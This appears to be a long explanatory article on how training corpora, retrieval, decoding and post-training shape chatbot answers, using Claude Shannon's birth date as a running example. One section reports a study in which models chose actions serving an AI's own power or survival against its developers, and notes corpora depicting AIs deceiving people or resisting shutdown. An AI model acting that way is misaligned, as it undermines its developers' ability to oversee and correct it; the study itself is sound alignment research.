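# How training data, retrieval and decoding determine what a chatbot says

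## From question to answer: the stages that shape a reply

The most widely used chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on a large language model, a program that takes in text and gives a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Some of what a chatbot says comes from the text its developers trained the model on, and some comes from web pages it looked up just before replying. The reply also depends on instructions the user never sees and on chance, because most chatbots pick their words partly at random.

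A single factual question can pass through all these stages. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, includes a sample record of a model being asked when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The model writes a line about searching and then a query, "claude shannon birth date". Anthropic's servers run the search and return the Wikipedia article on Shannon. The model then writes that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and links to the article.

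### What training fixes in advance

The process that produced that sentence began long before anyone typed the question. Developers first collect and filter a very large body of text, the corpus, and split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model gets a run of tokens from the corpus and predicts the next one. A training program measures the prediction's error and adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, to reduce it. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a model that continues "to be or not to" with "the". The adjustment makes "the" less likely there and "be" more likely.

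Developers then post-train the model, using example answers, people's preferences between answers and other rewards to turn it from a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training changes the same weights that pretraining set, and Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against picturing it as a removable filter over a neutral core.

After training, the weights stay fixed while the model answers. The model's memory is what it can state from its weights alone, which research papers call parametric knowledge. Lin describes it as a lossy compression of the training data. If Shannon's birth date survives the compression, it is stored as a pattern across a great many numbers, with no record of the documents it came from, which is a large part of why it is hard to trace an answer back to training text.

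### The model and the product around it

A language model by itself cannot look anything up. Chatbot products combine the model with software that keeps the conversation, adds instructions, runs searches and sometimes blocks a reply. Before each reply, the product assembles a context, which is all the text the model receives as input. For the Shannon question, the context would hold a system prompt (instructions from the developer, placed before the user's message), the conversation so far, the question itself and, after the search, the retrieved passages. Searching for and selecting these passages is called retrieval. Some products also store notes about the user and copy them into the context, which can make the model seem to have learned from earlier chats.

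The same model can therefore work from different contexts. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's web and phone apps put a system prompt at the start of every conversation, and updates to it do not apply to programmers who call the model directly. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version, which it uses in some chats with web search off, but it does not publish the versions it uses with search on. Someone who asks about Shannon in the app with search on therefore cannot read everything the answer depended on.

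Confusing the model with the product leads to wrong explanations, and even careful writers can disagree about which is responsible for a reply. DeepSeek R1 is a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. In the official app, it refused to criticise China's ruling party. CSET reports that the refusals disappeared when people ran the raw weights themselves, and attributes the difference to the surrounding system. Lin says that filters on the company's servers do interrupt or overwrite replies, but that part of the censorship is in the weights. Lin is probably right, because independent groups retrained or edited the weights to remove the refusals, which would have been pointless if the app had caused all of them.

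Whether a chatbot searches also depends on both the model and the product built around it. Anthropic writes that Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when stable knowledge is enough. Shannon's birth date will not change, so a reply without a search would also have fitted that guidance. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 prompts to models from four companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat ran searches on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. The researchers then gave OpenAI models one another's search instructions. Under the instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, o4-mini searched on 478 prompts instead of its usual 634, which was still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat under the same instructions. The difference between the two therefore comes partly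 from the instructions and partly from the models themselves.

### One token at a time

With the context in place, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the reply so far is "Claude Shannon was born on April 30," and each year is a single token, the model might give 0.97 to "1916", 0.01 to "1917", and the remaining 0.02 to everything else (these numbers are invented). Decoding is the rule that picks one token from those probabilities. It may always take the most probable token, or it may draw at random after a setting called temperature has made the probabilities more or less even. The software adds the chosen token to the context and the model computes new probabilities, repeating the process until the model produces an end-of-reply marker.

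Lin separates the distribution a model has learned from the sample a user sees. Because a reply is one draw from that distribution, asking once cannot show whether "1916" had a probability of 0.97 or 0.4.

The model produced the search query token by token, in the same loop that produced the reply. The software detected the query in the output, ran the search and put the results into the context. The weights therefore affect which passages are retrieved as well as how the model uses them.

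### The stages in one formula

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, wrote search and generation into a single equation and gave the combination the name it still has, usually shortened to RAG. Their system searched a copy of Wikipedia cut into 21 million chunks of 100 words. For each of the top few chunks it computed how probable the answer would be given that chunk, weighted the result by how strongly the search favoured the chunk, and added everything up. Later systems put the retrieved passages into the context together, so that the model can draw on several at once. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) places that change in 2021, with a system called FiD. For a present-day chatbot it makes sense, then, to let C stand for a whole set of passages:

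$$P(y \mid q) = \sum_{C} P(C \mid q) \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid q, C, y_{<t})$$

The probability that question q, which includes the system prompt and the earlier conversation, gets answer y is a sum over all the sets of passages C that the search might return. Each term multiplies the probability of getting that set by the probability that the model, given the set, writes exactly this answer. The second probability is a product with one factor per token, and each factor depends on the question, the passages and the tokens already written. The sum includes the empty set, which covers the case where no search takes place.

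| Stage | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Corpus, pretraining and post-training | The weights, and so every token factor P(yₜ given q, C and the tokens so far); also part of P(C given q), because the model writes the search queries |
| System prompt and conversation | Part of q, which appears in both factors |
| Retrieval | P(C given q) |
| Decoding | Which token the software takes from each set of probabilities; any rule other than a plain random draw replaces the token factors with reshaped ones |

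In the formula, all searching finishes before the answer's first token. This is a slight simplification, because a product may search several times within one turn. P(C given q) then has to cover the whole chain of searches.

The sum matters because the same question does not always retrieve the same pages. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) put 10,000 questions, three times each, to Reddit Answers, a search chatbot that draws on posts from the forum site Reddit. For questions from large communities, two runs of the same question retrieved an identical set of posts in only 41.8% of pairs. The two answers were nearly identical in 89.6% of the pairs with matching sets, but in only one of the 8,657 pairs with different sets. In that product, almost all the variation between runs comes from P(C given q). Tightening the decoding would not have made its answers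 consistent, though a product with looser decoding might show more variation in the token factors. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, notes that even a temperature of zero holds neither the index nor the retrieval constant.

The two factors are also linked. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, found that ChatGPT included a brand in its search queries in 67% of cases when its model already named that brand when answering the question without search, and in 11% of cases when it did not.

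The product over tokens matters too, because the balance between passage and memory can shift mid-phrase. Lewis and colleagues built a second version of their system that could draw on a different document for each token, and had it write quiz clues. In a clue about Ernest Hemingway, the system gave heavy weight to a document that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* when it generated the token "Sun". After the first token of the title, the weight spread evenly over the documents. When the researchers gave the opening words "The Sun" to the same kind of language model without retrieval, it completed the title. This suggests that the system drew on a passage to choose the book but could complete the title from memory.

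### Why several stages can be the right answer

The Wikipedia article that the search returned includes a sentence with Shannon's birth date. Training corpora usually include Wikipedia too, so the model was very probably trained on the same sentence.

In an invented example, the search returns passages containing the date 70% of the time. A model that has memorized the date writes it with probability 0.98 when the passages contain it and 0.80 when they don't, so the formula gives 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.926. With search switched off, the probability is 0.80. A model whose corpus never mentioned Shannon writes the right date with probability 0.95 when the passages contain it and 0.02 when they don't, which gives 0.671 with search and 0.02 without it.

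Removing the search lowers the result by 0.126, and removing the memory lowers it by 0.255. Removing both lowers it by 0.906, far more than the two separate drops added together. The Wikipedia page and the corpus both contributed to the answer, but calculating what percentage each contributed requires a further rule for dividing the overlap.

Real systems can sometimes answer correctly even when retrieval fails. Lewis and colleagues tested their system on questions that people had typed into a search engine. When none of the retrieved documents contained the correct answer, the system still got 11.8% of the questions right, using what it had learned in training or partial clues in the documents.

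Philosophers and computer scientists who study causation distinguish overdetermination from preemption. In overdetermination, two causes both operate and either would have been enough. In preemption, either would have been enough, but one keeps the other from operating. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) illustrates preemption with a loan applicant, Alice, whom a lender turns down because of her gender. The lender never checks her credit, so her credit score plays no part, though a higher one would not have got her the loan either. Preemption also occurs when a chatbot copies the date from the page without using the same date stored in its weights. If the page and the weights both raise the probability of "1916", the date is overdetermined, but the reply reads the same in both cases.

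### What agrees, what caused it, what would have changed it

"Where did that answer come from?" can mean three different things, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

Sometimes a person only wants to know which texts support a claim, whether or not the claim came from them. This can be checked by comparing the claim with the texts. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call this corroborative attribution and observe that it does not depend on the model, since the same sources would corroborate the same output from another model. Their example is the answer that the moon is 3,475 kilometres across. Any sound astronomy page would support it, even one written after the model was trained.

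Provenance is where a claim actually came from, meaning what caused it. For training documents, Worledge and colleagues call this contributive attribution and define it by comparing the real model with one trained on the same data minus a single document. Under one version of the definition, the document contributed if the second model would say "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if it would say "3,475,000 meters", which means the same as the original answer.

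That definition counts something as a cause of an answer only if the answer would have been different without it, which fails for well-known facts. Many documents give the moon's diameter. Removing any one of them would leave the answer unchanged, so none would count as contributing, even though the model learned the figure from them. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) argues more generally that explanations miss both overdetermination and preemption if they only test whether the outcome would have differed without one factor. Worledge and colleagues also describe a graded version, which measures how much the model's error on the answer would change. It can detect small contributions, but it still considers the effect of removing only one document at a time.

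Agreement between a passage and a model's answer is also weak evidence that the passage caused the answer. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched a corpus of 160 billion tokens for the passages behind a model's factual answers. An ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, while a method based on the model's training signal was better at finding passages that raised the probability of the answer. Some of the passages that raised the probability only reinforced a common name or a typical kind of answer. The passages that stated the fact and those that influenced the answer overlapped more in larger models with more training. Agreement can be misleading for retrieved passages too. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested six fairly small models and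 found that between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could check came from the model's memory, even though the retrieved passages had originally contained the same value.

In the Shannon record, the snippet that Anthropic's sample quotes as evidence gives his dates of birth and death but breaks off before any birthplace. The birthplace, Petoskey, may come from further down the article or equally from the model's memory, and the record alone doesn't show which.

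If the Wikipedia article is removed from the search results, the model will probably still give the right date, because it learned the date in training or another page supplies it. If the article stays but 1916 is changed to 1936 throughout the retrieved passages, the kind of edit Abbas and colleagues made, a model that relies on those passages will give the wrong year.

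## How the training corpus sets what a model can say from memory

A model can state Claude Shannon's birth date from memory only if its developers included pages giving the date in its training text, and if it trained on those pages often enough to memorize the date. Most companies keep their selection of text secret, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes its own. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps from web crawl to finished model, and the institute released the training text along with the models, which have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, or weights.

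### From crawl to corpus

The team started with 104 snapshots of the web, running up to the end of 2024, from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies web pages in bulk. The snapshots held 252.6 billion documents. The team removed spam and adult sites, very short and very long pages, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and pages that a language detector did not class as English, which left 38.8 billion documents. This filtering removes any fact that appears only on Indonesian-language pages, however well known it is in Indonesia.

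The team removed duplicates next. A crawl often contains many copies of the same page, because the crawler returns to it and because sites copy one another. Exact copies made up 67% of what remained. The team then removed near-copies, such as one article under two different site headers, and kept the version with the latest crawl date. So if a site corrected a date between two crawls, the corrected page is more likely to stay in the corpus. Finally, the team cut long strings that recurred across documents, mostly boilerplate, which left 9.7 billion documents.

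Removing duplicates changes how often each fact appears in the training data. Suppose 300 sites carry the same agency story word for word, while 300 journalists each write their own story about another event. After deduplication, about one copy of the agency story remains, along with all 300 stories about the other event.

The team then sorted the pages into 24 topics and, within each topic, into 20 tiers of quality. The program that scored quality was trained on good examples drawn from chatbot conversations, instruction data and a forum where people ask for simple explanations, and on bad examples drawn from a sample of web text. A page therefore scores well if it reads like a helpful answer. Pages in the top 5% could enter the training mix up to seven times, while the worst pages were dropped (the bottom 40% in the paper's example). A clear short biography of Shannon might therefore appear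 in the mix seven times, while a poorly written page with the same date might be left out.

To decide how much of each topic and source to use, the team trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters on different mixtures. They then fitted a regression that predicted test results from the mixture, and picked the mixture with the best predicted results. The chosen mixture favoured science, mathematics and software heavily. In a trial with a larger model, it gave worse results on 13 of 54 tasks than the web's natural proportions did. The choice of tests therefore has some influence on what the model knows.

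| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the training mix | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| Program code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Research papers with their formulas | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |

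About one in eighty of the crawled web documents, 3.15 billion in total, reached the final mix. The model trained on the mathematical pages four and a half times on average, but about a third of the Wikipedia text was not used in this stage. The Wikipedia copy dates from March 2023 and the web pages run to December 2024, so the model's knowledge has no single cutoff date. The team also removed PDFs that looked private, such as bank statements, which makes the model less likely to have learned personal details from them.

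### Extra weight at the end of training

After a main stage of nearly 6 trillion tokens, Olmo 3 went through midtraining, a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens of a quite different mix. Much of that text was mathematics problems, code, worked reasoning and questions with answers, all written by other language models. About 3 billion tokens are questions and answers that a model wrote from Wikipedia passages, which adds to the small amount of Wikipedia text in the main stage. Similarly, the largest late mix for the institute's previous models repeated the Wikipedia material four times, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025).

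The late stage is under 2% of the tokens, but it changes the answers considerably. When Ettinger and colleagues left question-and-answer and instruction data out of the mix, the model scored 65.9 on open question answering and 60.8 on mathematics. When they left out mathematics, code and reasoning instead, it scored 72.5 on question answering and 27.5 on mathematics. The mix they chose scored 73.1 and 57.3. The seven-point difference in question answering probably isn't all new knowledge. The team describes part of the aim as drawing out what the model has already learned, and text written as questions would help with that.

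### How often is often enough

Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, measured how often a fact must appear in training for a model to recall it. They trained eight small models, of four designs and 172 to 432 million parameters, on the same copy of English Wikipedia. For each fact in a multiple-choice test, they counted the sentences that mentioned both parts of the fact, such as the Boeing 747 and its manufacturer. The models got 79% to 89% right on facts with at least 1,024 such sentences, and 26% to 33% on rarer facts.

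They also fitted a curve for the chance that a model gets a fact right after x such sentences:

$$F(x) = 1 - \frac{0.88}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}$$

The exponent α differs between models and was highest, at 0.120, for a 360-million-parameter model of the Llama design. For that model, the curve predicts 12% accuracy for facts with no mentions (some answers are guessable), 34% for ten mentions and 62% for a thousand. Every tenfold increase in mentions removes about a quarter of the remaining errors. The curve underestimates accuracy for the most frequent facts, 85% of which the same model got right, but its general shape matters for curation. Adding ten pages about a famous person changes almost nothing, while removing ten about an obscure person may leave the model unable to recall the fact.

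Repeating a sentence also affects what a model learns differently from stating the same fact in varied wording. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, tested this with artificial data. They placed 100 pairs of made-up tokens, which served as facts, inside sequences from ten templates and varied how many templates each fact appeared in. They then asked very small models to complete a fact inside a template where it had never appeared. The models always eventually learned the facts in familiar templates. When each fact had appeared in only one or two templates, recall in a new one could fail, and in some set-ups no amount of further training fixed it. More variety slowed learning at first but improved recall later. Real text is far messier, so the experiment is only suggestive, but it is consistent with deleting copies of a text while keeping restatements of the same fact.

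What a model can recall also depends on how often a subject and the answer to a question about it appear together in the training text. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) marked the mentions of some 7 million people, places and things in English Wikipedia, including indirect ones like "he" or "the team", and trained twelve models of up to 1 billion parameters on the text. The number of passages containing both the subject and the answer predicted right answers better than the number about either one alone, or Wikipedia page views, the usual stand-in for fame. A long article on Shannon does little to help a model recall his birth year if it never gives the year. When the subject and answer shared many passages, a contrary sentence in the context was also less likely to change the model's answer.

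The two Wikipedia studies differ on which facts larger models recall better. Gottesman and colleagues found that size helped with facts that had 100 or more shared passages but did little for rarer ones. Christoph and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with larger models gaining on rare facts and showing no clear gain on common ones. The test format may explain some of the difference. Christoph's models chose from given answers, where even a weak memory of the fact can be enough to pick the right one, while Gottesman's had to produce the answer themselves. Both studies also tested only small models.

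### A formula for recall

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (May 2026) studied much larger models and combined model size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and ran the 8,913 references they received through an automatic checker. Each reference's score depended on how well its title, authors, year, venue and identifier matched a real work, and contradicted details lowered it. They multiplied this score by a relevance score to get a quality between 0 and 1. Matthew Smith co-founded the checking service, which is a conflict of interest, but the other four authors ran the comparison with human judges, in which the service never passed a fabricated reference as real.

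Across 16 models the best fit was

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

P is the number of parameters, and the coefficients reproduce the measured scores only if P is in billions. S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research, and serves as a proxy for how much the models read about it. OpenAlex lists 1,222,665 works on climate change and 32 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. For an 8-billion-parameter model and climate change, the sum inside the brackets is 1.34 + 2.80 − 5.19 = −1.05, and σ turns that into 0.26. The other three cases work the same way:

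| Model size | Climate change | School dropout prevention in rural areas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.35 |

The large model does better on the rare topic than the small model does on the common topic. A tenfold increase in parameters adds 1.48 to the sum, and a tenfold increase in literature adds 0.46. Ten times the parameters therefore make up for a literature about 1,600 times smaller.

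Smith and colleagues motivate the formula with an account of how networks store concepts. A model holds far more concepts than it has independent directions to represent them in, so the representations overlap, and reading one out picks up interference from the rest. In a space of N dimensions, two random directions overlap by about 1/√N. The model can recall a concept when its signal, which grows with its frequency in training, exceeds the interference. More parameters lower the interference and more mentions raise the signal. These effects multiply in the signal-to-noise ratio, so their logarithms add in the formula. The S-shaped function is a convenient way to keep the result between 0 and 1, and Smith and colleagues do not claim to have derived it.

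The formula accounts for 60% of the variance over the 16 models and 24 topics. Size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 points. For single families of models, such as Meta's Llama, the paper reports between 74% and 94%, but each family has only three to six members in the data, and a line through three points will almost always fit well. Factors the formula leaves out can have large effects. Averaged over the topics, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 0.32, while the Qwen3 model of the same size scored 0.05 with its reasoning mode off.

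Increasing a model's size is, on its own, an inefficient way to teach it rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the study whose size is public, has 1.6 trillion parameters, and it scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the second topic would take about 50 trillion parameters (the rounded coefficients give closer to 33 trillion). Both figures are far outside the range of the data. They recommend retrieval for such topics instead.

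S is the weak spot because it stands in for how often a topic appears in the training corpus, which the team could not count for any of the 38 models. S also cannot separate the number of facts there are to know about a topic from how often each fact is repeated, and a topic with many papers may have more of both. The task also gives a model more choice on larger topics. A model asked for ten works on education can name the ten most famous of nearly 6 million, while one asked about rural school dropout has to find ten out of 32. Some of the apparent effect of frequency could just be this freedom to choose.

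A second measurement in the same paper partly avoids the problem because it is based on individual works. Among the references that a model recalled correctly, the median citation count was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion. Works with many citations presumably appear in more training documents, so the larger model seems able to recall works that appear in fewer of them. This is still a correlation, since nobody varied how often a work appeared. It fits Christoph and colleagues' result about size better than Gottesman and colleagues'.

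### Names, wording and forgetting

Counting mentions of a person assumes that a model that has learned a fact can recall it under any of that person's names. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested this assumption by asking for the same fact under different names. They took alternative names from Wikipedia's redirects, the pages that send a reader from "NYT" to "The New York Times". When asked for David Guetta's occupation, a 12-billion-parameter model called Pythia answered "DJ", but for Jack Back, one of Guetta's pseudonyms, it answered "actor". The model also gave the wrong sport for José García Castro but the right one under his alternative name, Pepillo II.

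In a preliminary check, Pythia gave one right answer and one wrong one for 23.7% of such pairs. Across the 13 models in the main test, changes in spelling or accents had fairly little effect, while aliases and abbreviations often changed whether the answer was right.

The team then tested whether accuracy is more closely related to how often the corpus mentions the entity under any of its names or how often it uses the name in the question. The two counts rise together, so they computed the correlation of each with accuracy while holding the other constant. For Pythia, the correlation was 0.14 for the entity count and 0.07 for the name count. So text that calls him David Guetta does seem to help with questions about Jack Back, though not fully. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the name count had the slightly higher correlation, at 0.08 against 0.06. All these correlations are small, so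 how often a corpus mentions someone is only a weak guide to whether a model will get a particular question about them right.

Gottesman and colleagues found a related pattern among facts with over a thousand shared passages. The facts their model got right had a higher share of passages that explicitly named both the subject and the answer than the ones it got wrong. A model probably learns less from a pronoun than from a name, but they did not test this by swapping one for the other.

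The researchers also tested their 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps. They counted a fact as learned when the answer changed from wrong to right between two checks, and as forgotten when the reverse happened. The model learned more frequent facts more often, but it also forgot them more often. It forgot 5.2% of facts with over a thousand mentions and learned 8% of facts with one to ten mentions. It gained the most in the last 20,000 steps, even though the training program was making its smallest adjustments to the weights by then. If developers had stopped training a released model a little earlier, some of its answers would be different, even with the same corpus.

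### Changing the corpus and measuring the answers

Most of the evidence on frequency is observational. Training the same model twice on different text is a cleaner test, but researchers rarely do it because it is expensive.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of removing training text about an area of biology that is open to misuse. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without that text. Their strictest filter dropped documents containing two or more terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage and 9% in the final stage. Always picking the longest option scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test for this subject, so the researchers set aside the questions that other models could guess and also ran a version in which the model judged each answer without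 seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance when they judged answers this way. The researchers saw no decline on general tests.

The gap also persisted through further training on some 300 million tokens of text from the missing field, whereas a few hundred steps of such training usually restore knowledge that developers have only suppressed after pretraining. Adding false text about the subject worked less well than leaving the subject out, and models trained on deliberately wrong documents often scored higher on the test afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the wrong text still taught the models the field's vocabulary, which helps with guessing.

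The filter removed the model's memory of the subject but not its ability to read about it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of research papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the context. The filtered models did well when the abstract was included. A chatbot built on such a model could therefore answer questions on the subject if it had a search tool, and the content of its good answers would nearly always come from the retrieved page.

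In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training corpus affects how a model behaves as well as what it knows. Corpora contain a lot of text about AI, from science fiction to safety research, and much of it shows AI systems deceiving people or resisting shutdown. A model that learns to predict such text might learn to behave the same way. The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on four versions of a corpus. One was unfiltered, and one had most discussion of AI removed. The other two were unfiltered but had about 1% of extra synthetic text about AIs in difficult situations, which chose badly in one version and well in the other. Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning that it served the AI's own power or survival against its developers' wishes. The table gives the share of misaligned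 choices for two sets of questions. The team wrote synthetic documents about situations like those in the first set, but none for the second.

| Corpus | Questions with matching synthetic documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added text about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Added text about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Random choice would pick the misaligned action half the time, so 45% and 51% both describe a model with hardly any preference. The evidence that gloomy stories about AI make a model less aligned is therefore fairly weak, especially since the effect vanishes on the second set of questions. The effect of the positive text is much harder to dismiss because it is large and carries over to situations that the added documents did not cover.

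Some of this effect also survives later training. After identical post-training, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on added positive text. Oddly, the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour now did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of the behaviour in pretraining made it easier for post-training to target. Adding the positive text only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, another sign that late text has more effect than its volume suggests.

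### Copying and recombining

When a model answers from memory, it may reproduce a training document word for word, which researchers call verbatim memorization, or it may state a fact it learned in different words. Earlier research reviewed by Smith and colleagues found that verbatim copying increases with model size and with the number of times a passage occurs in training. Removing duplicates therefore makes copying less likely, while repeating the best pages seven times makes copying of those pages more likely.

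Even when the exact text is in the corpus, the model may not be able to use it. Ettinger and colleagues searched the data mix for the late part of training for questions from the tests they planned to use, and found the whole of GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems. Removing the problems made the model slightly better at them, probably because the leaked copies had a different format from the test. The score on DROP, a reading test, fell after the clean-up. The model may have memorized answers before, or it may have lost useful practice on similar questions.

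Scholarly references offer a way to measure how much of a model's output is new, because each one can be checked for a matching real work. In Smith and colleagues' data, the checker could fully verify 72% of the references from the original 405-billion-parameter Llama and found no real work behind 13%. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the shares were 30% and 42%. Many of the remaining references were to real works but gave a wrong year, journal or co-author. The invented references were new in the sense that nobody had published such works, but the check used catalogues rather than the training corpus, so it cannot show whether an invented reference had already appeared on a web page.

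The names and titles in these references are much less new than the references as a whole. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 used only 62 first-author surnames across 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. The smallest Llama, with 1 billion parameters, produced 215 references, of which 22 checked out. Eight of its nine references on political science were to Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, a real book from 1971, each time with a different year. Searching the training text for one of those references would probably find no match, although the author and title both came from that text.

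## How post-training and developer instructions change which answers come out

A pretrained model can continue a question in many ways. After "When was Claude Shannon born?" it might give the year, add more quiz questions, or imitate a forum user who says to look it up, because web pages contain all of these. Post-training makes giving the year far more likely than the others.

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example conversations by predicting the next token, just as it did on the corpus. Its replies come to resemble the examples. People, or other models, then compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score. For mathematics and code, a program can often score the answer by checking whether it is right instead.

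### What a reward does to a probability

If developers trained a model to maximise the score alone, it could drift into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, give the usual objective, which for a single prompt is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

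Here x is the prompt with the rest of the context, y is an answer and r is its reward. The starting model is π_ref and the model in training is π. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are. It averages log(π/π_ref) over the new model's answers, and it is zero if both models give every answer the same probability. The number β sets the price of moving away. The best possible solution is

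$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

An answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), and Z(x) is the total that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This can be proved by writing the divergence as an average of logarithms, which turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*), where π* is the new distribution. The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when π equals π*.

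Suppose the starting model gives a certain answer 20% of the time, and the reward for that answer is 1 higher than for any other (these numbers are invented). With β at 0.5, the answer's weight becomes 0.2 × e² = 1.48, against 0.8 for all the others together. Its new probability is 1.48 / 2.28, or about 65%. The result depends heavily on β:

| β | New probability of the answer that started at 20% |
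|---|---|
| 2 | 29% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |

Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a reward difference of 1 means that 73% of raters prefer the higher-scoring answer. So in the bottom row of the table, about a quarter of raters would have picked the lower-scoring answer, yet the trained model almost never gives it.

The same arithmetic applies to refusals. If the starting model declines a dangerous request 2% of the time, and the reward for declining is 3 points higher than the reward for helping, then with β at 0.5 the refusal rate rises to 89%. If raters slightly prefer replies that open warmly or hedge a medical claim, those habits also become more common, even where the facts in the reply stay the same. Rewards can also change how readily a model follows a retrieved page that contradicts what it learned in training.

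Very unlikely answers stay unlikely unless the reward is very large. For example, with an advantage of 1 and β at 0.5, an answer's probability rises from one in a million to about seven in a million. Preference training is therefore a poor way to give a model a fact that its corpus lacked. Example answers and extra documents can teach the fact because they train the model on text that states it.

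### Narrower answers to open questions

Many requests have no single right answer. If raters scored a hundred decent jokes about coffee equally, the formula would leave their relative probabilities unchanged. Zhang and colleagues argue that raters do not do this, because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They write the reward as the answer's true usefulness plus a bonus for being typical:

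$$r(x,y) = u(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \text{noise}$$

Here u is the true usefulness and α sets the size of the bonus. The paper estimates α using HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It takes 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and correctness rating, and measures how probable each answer was under a pretrained model. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another, so raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful. Some of this preference may reflect real quality, since two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing is probably more predictable.

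With this reward in the formula, the solution becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto e^{u(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}$$

Any positive α makes the exponent 1 + α/β greater than 1, which favours the answers that were already common. Take three equally good jokes that the starting model tells 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and set α and β both to 0.5, so that the exponent is 2. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them gives 78%, 20% and 2%. With β at 0.1 the first joke would take over 98%. (These figures are invented too. Nobody outside the companies knows what values of β they use.)

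Training on example answers has a less consistent effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model's answers less or more varied than the target, depending on the model and the data. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the markers a chatbot's software puts around each turn of a conversation make answers to open-ended requests more alike, even at a high temperature.

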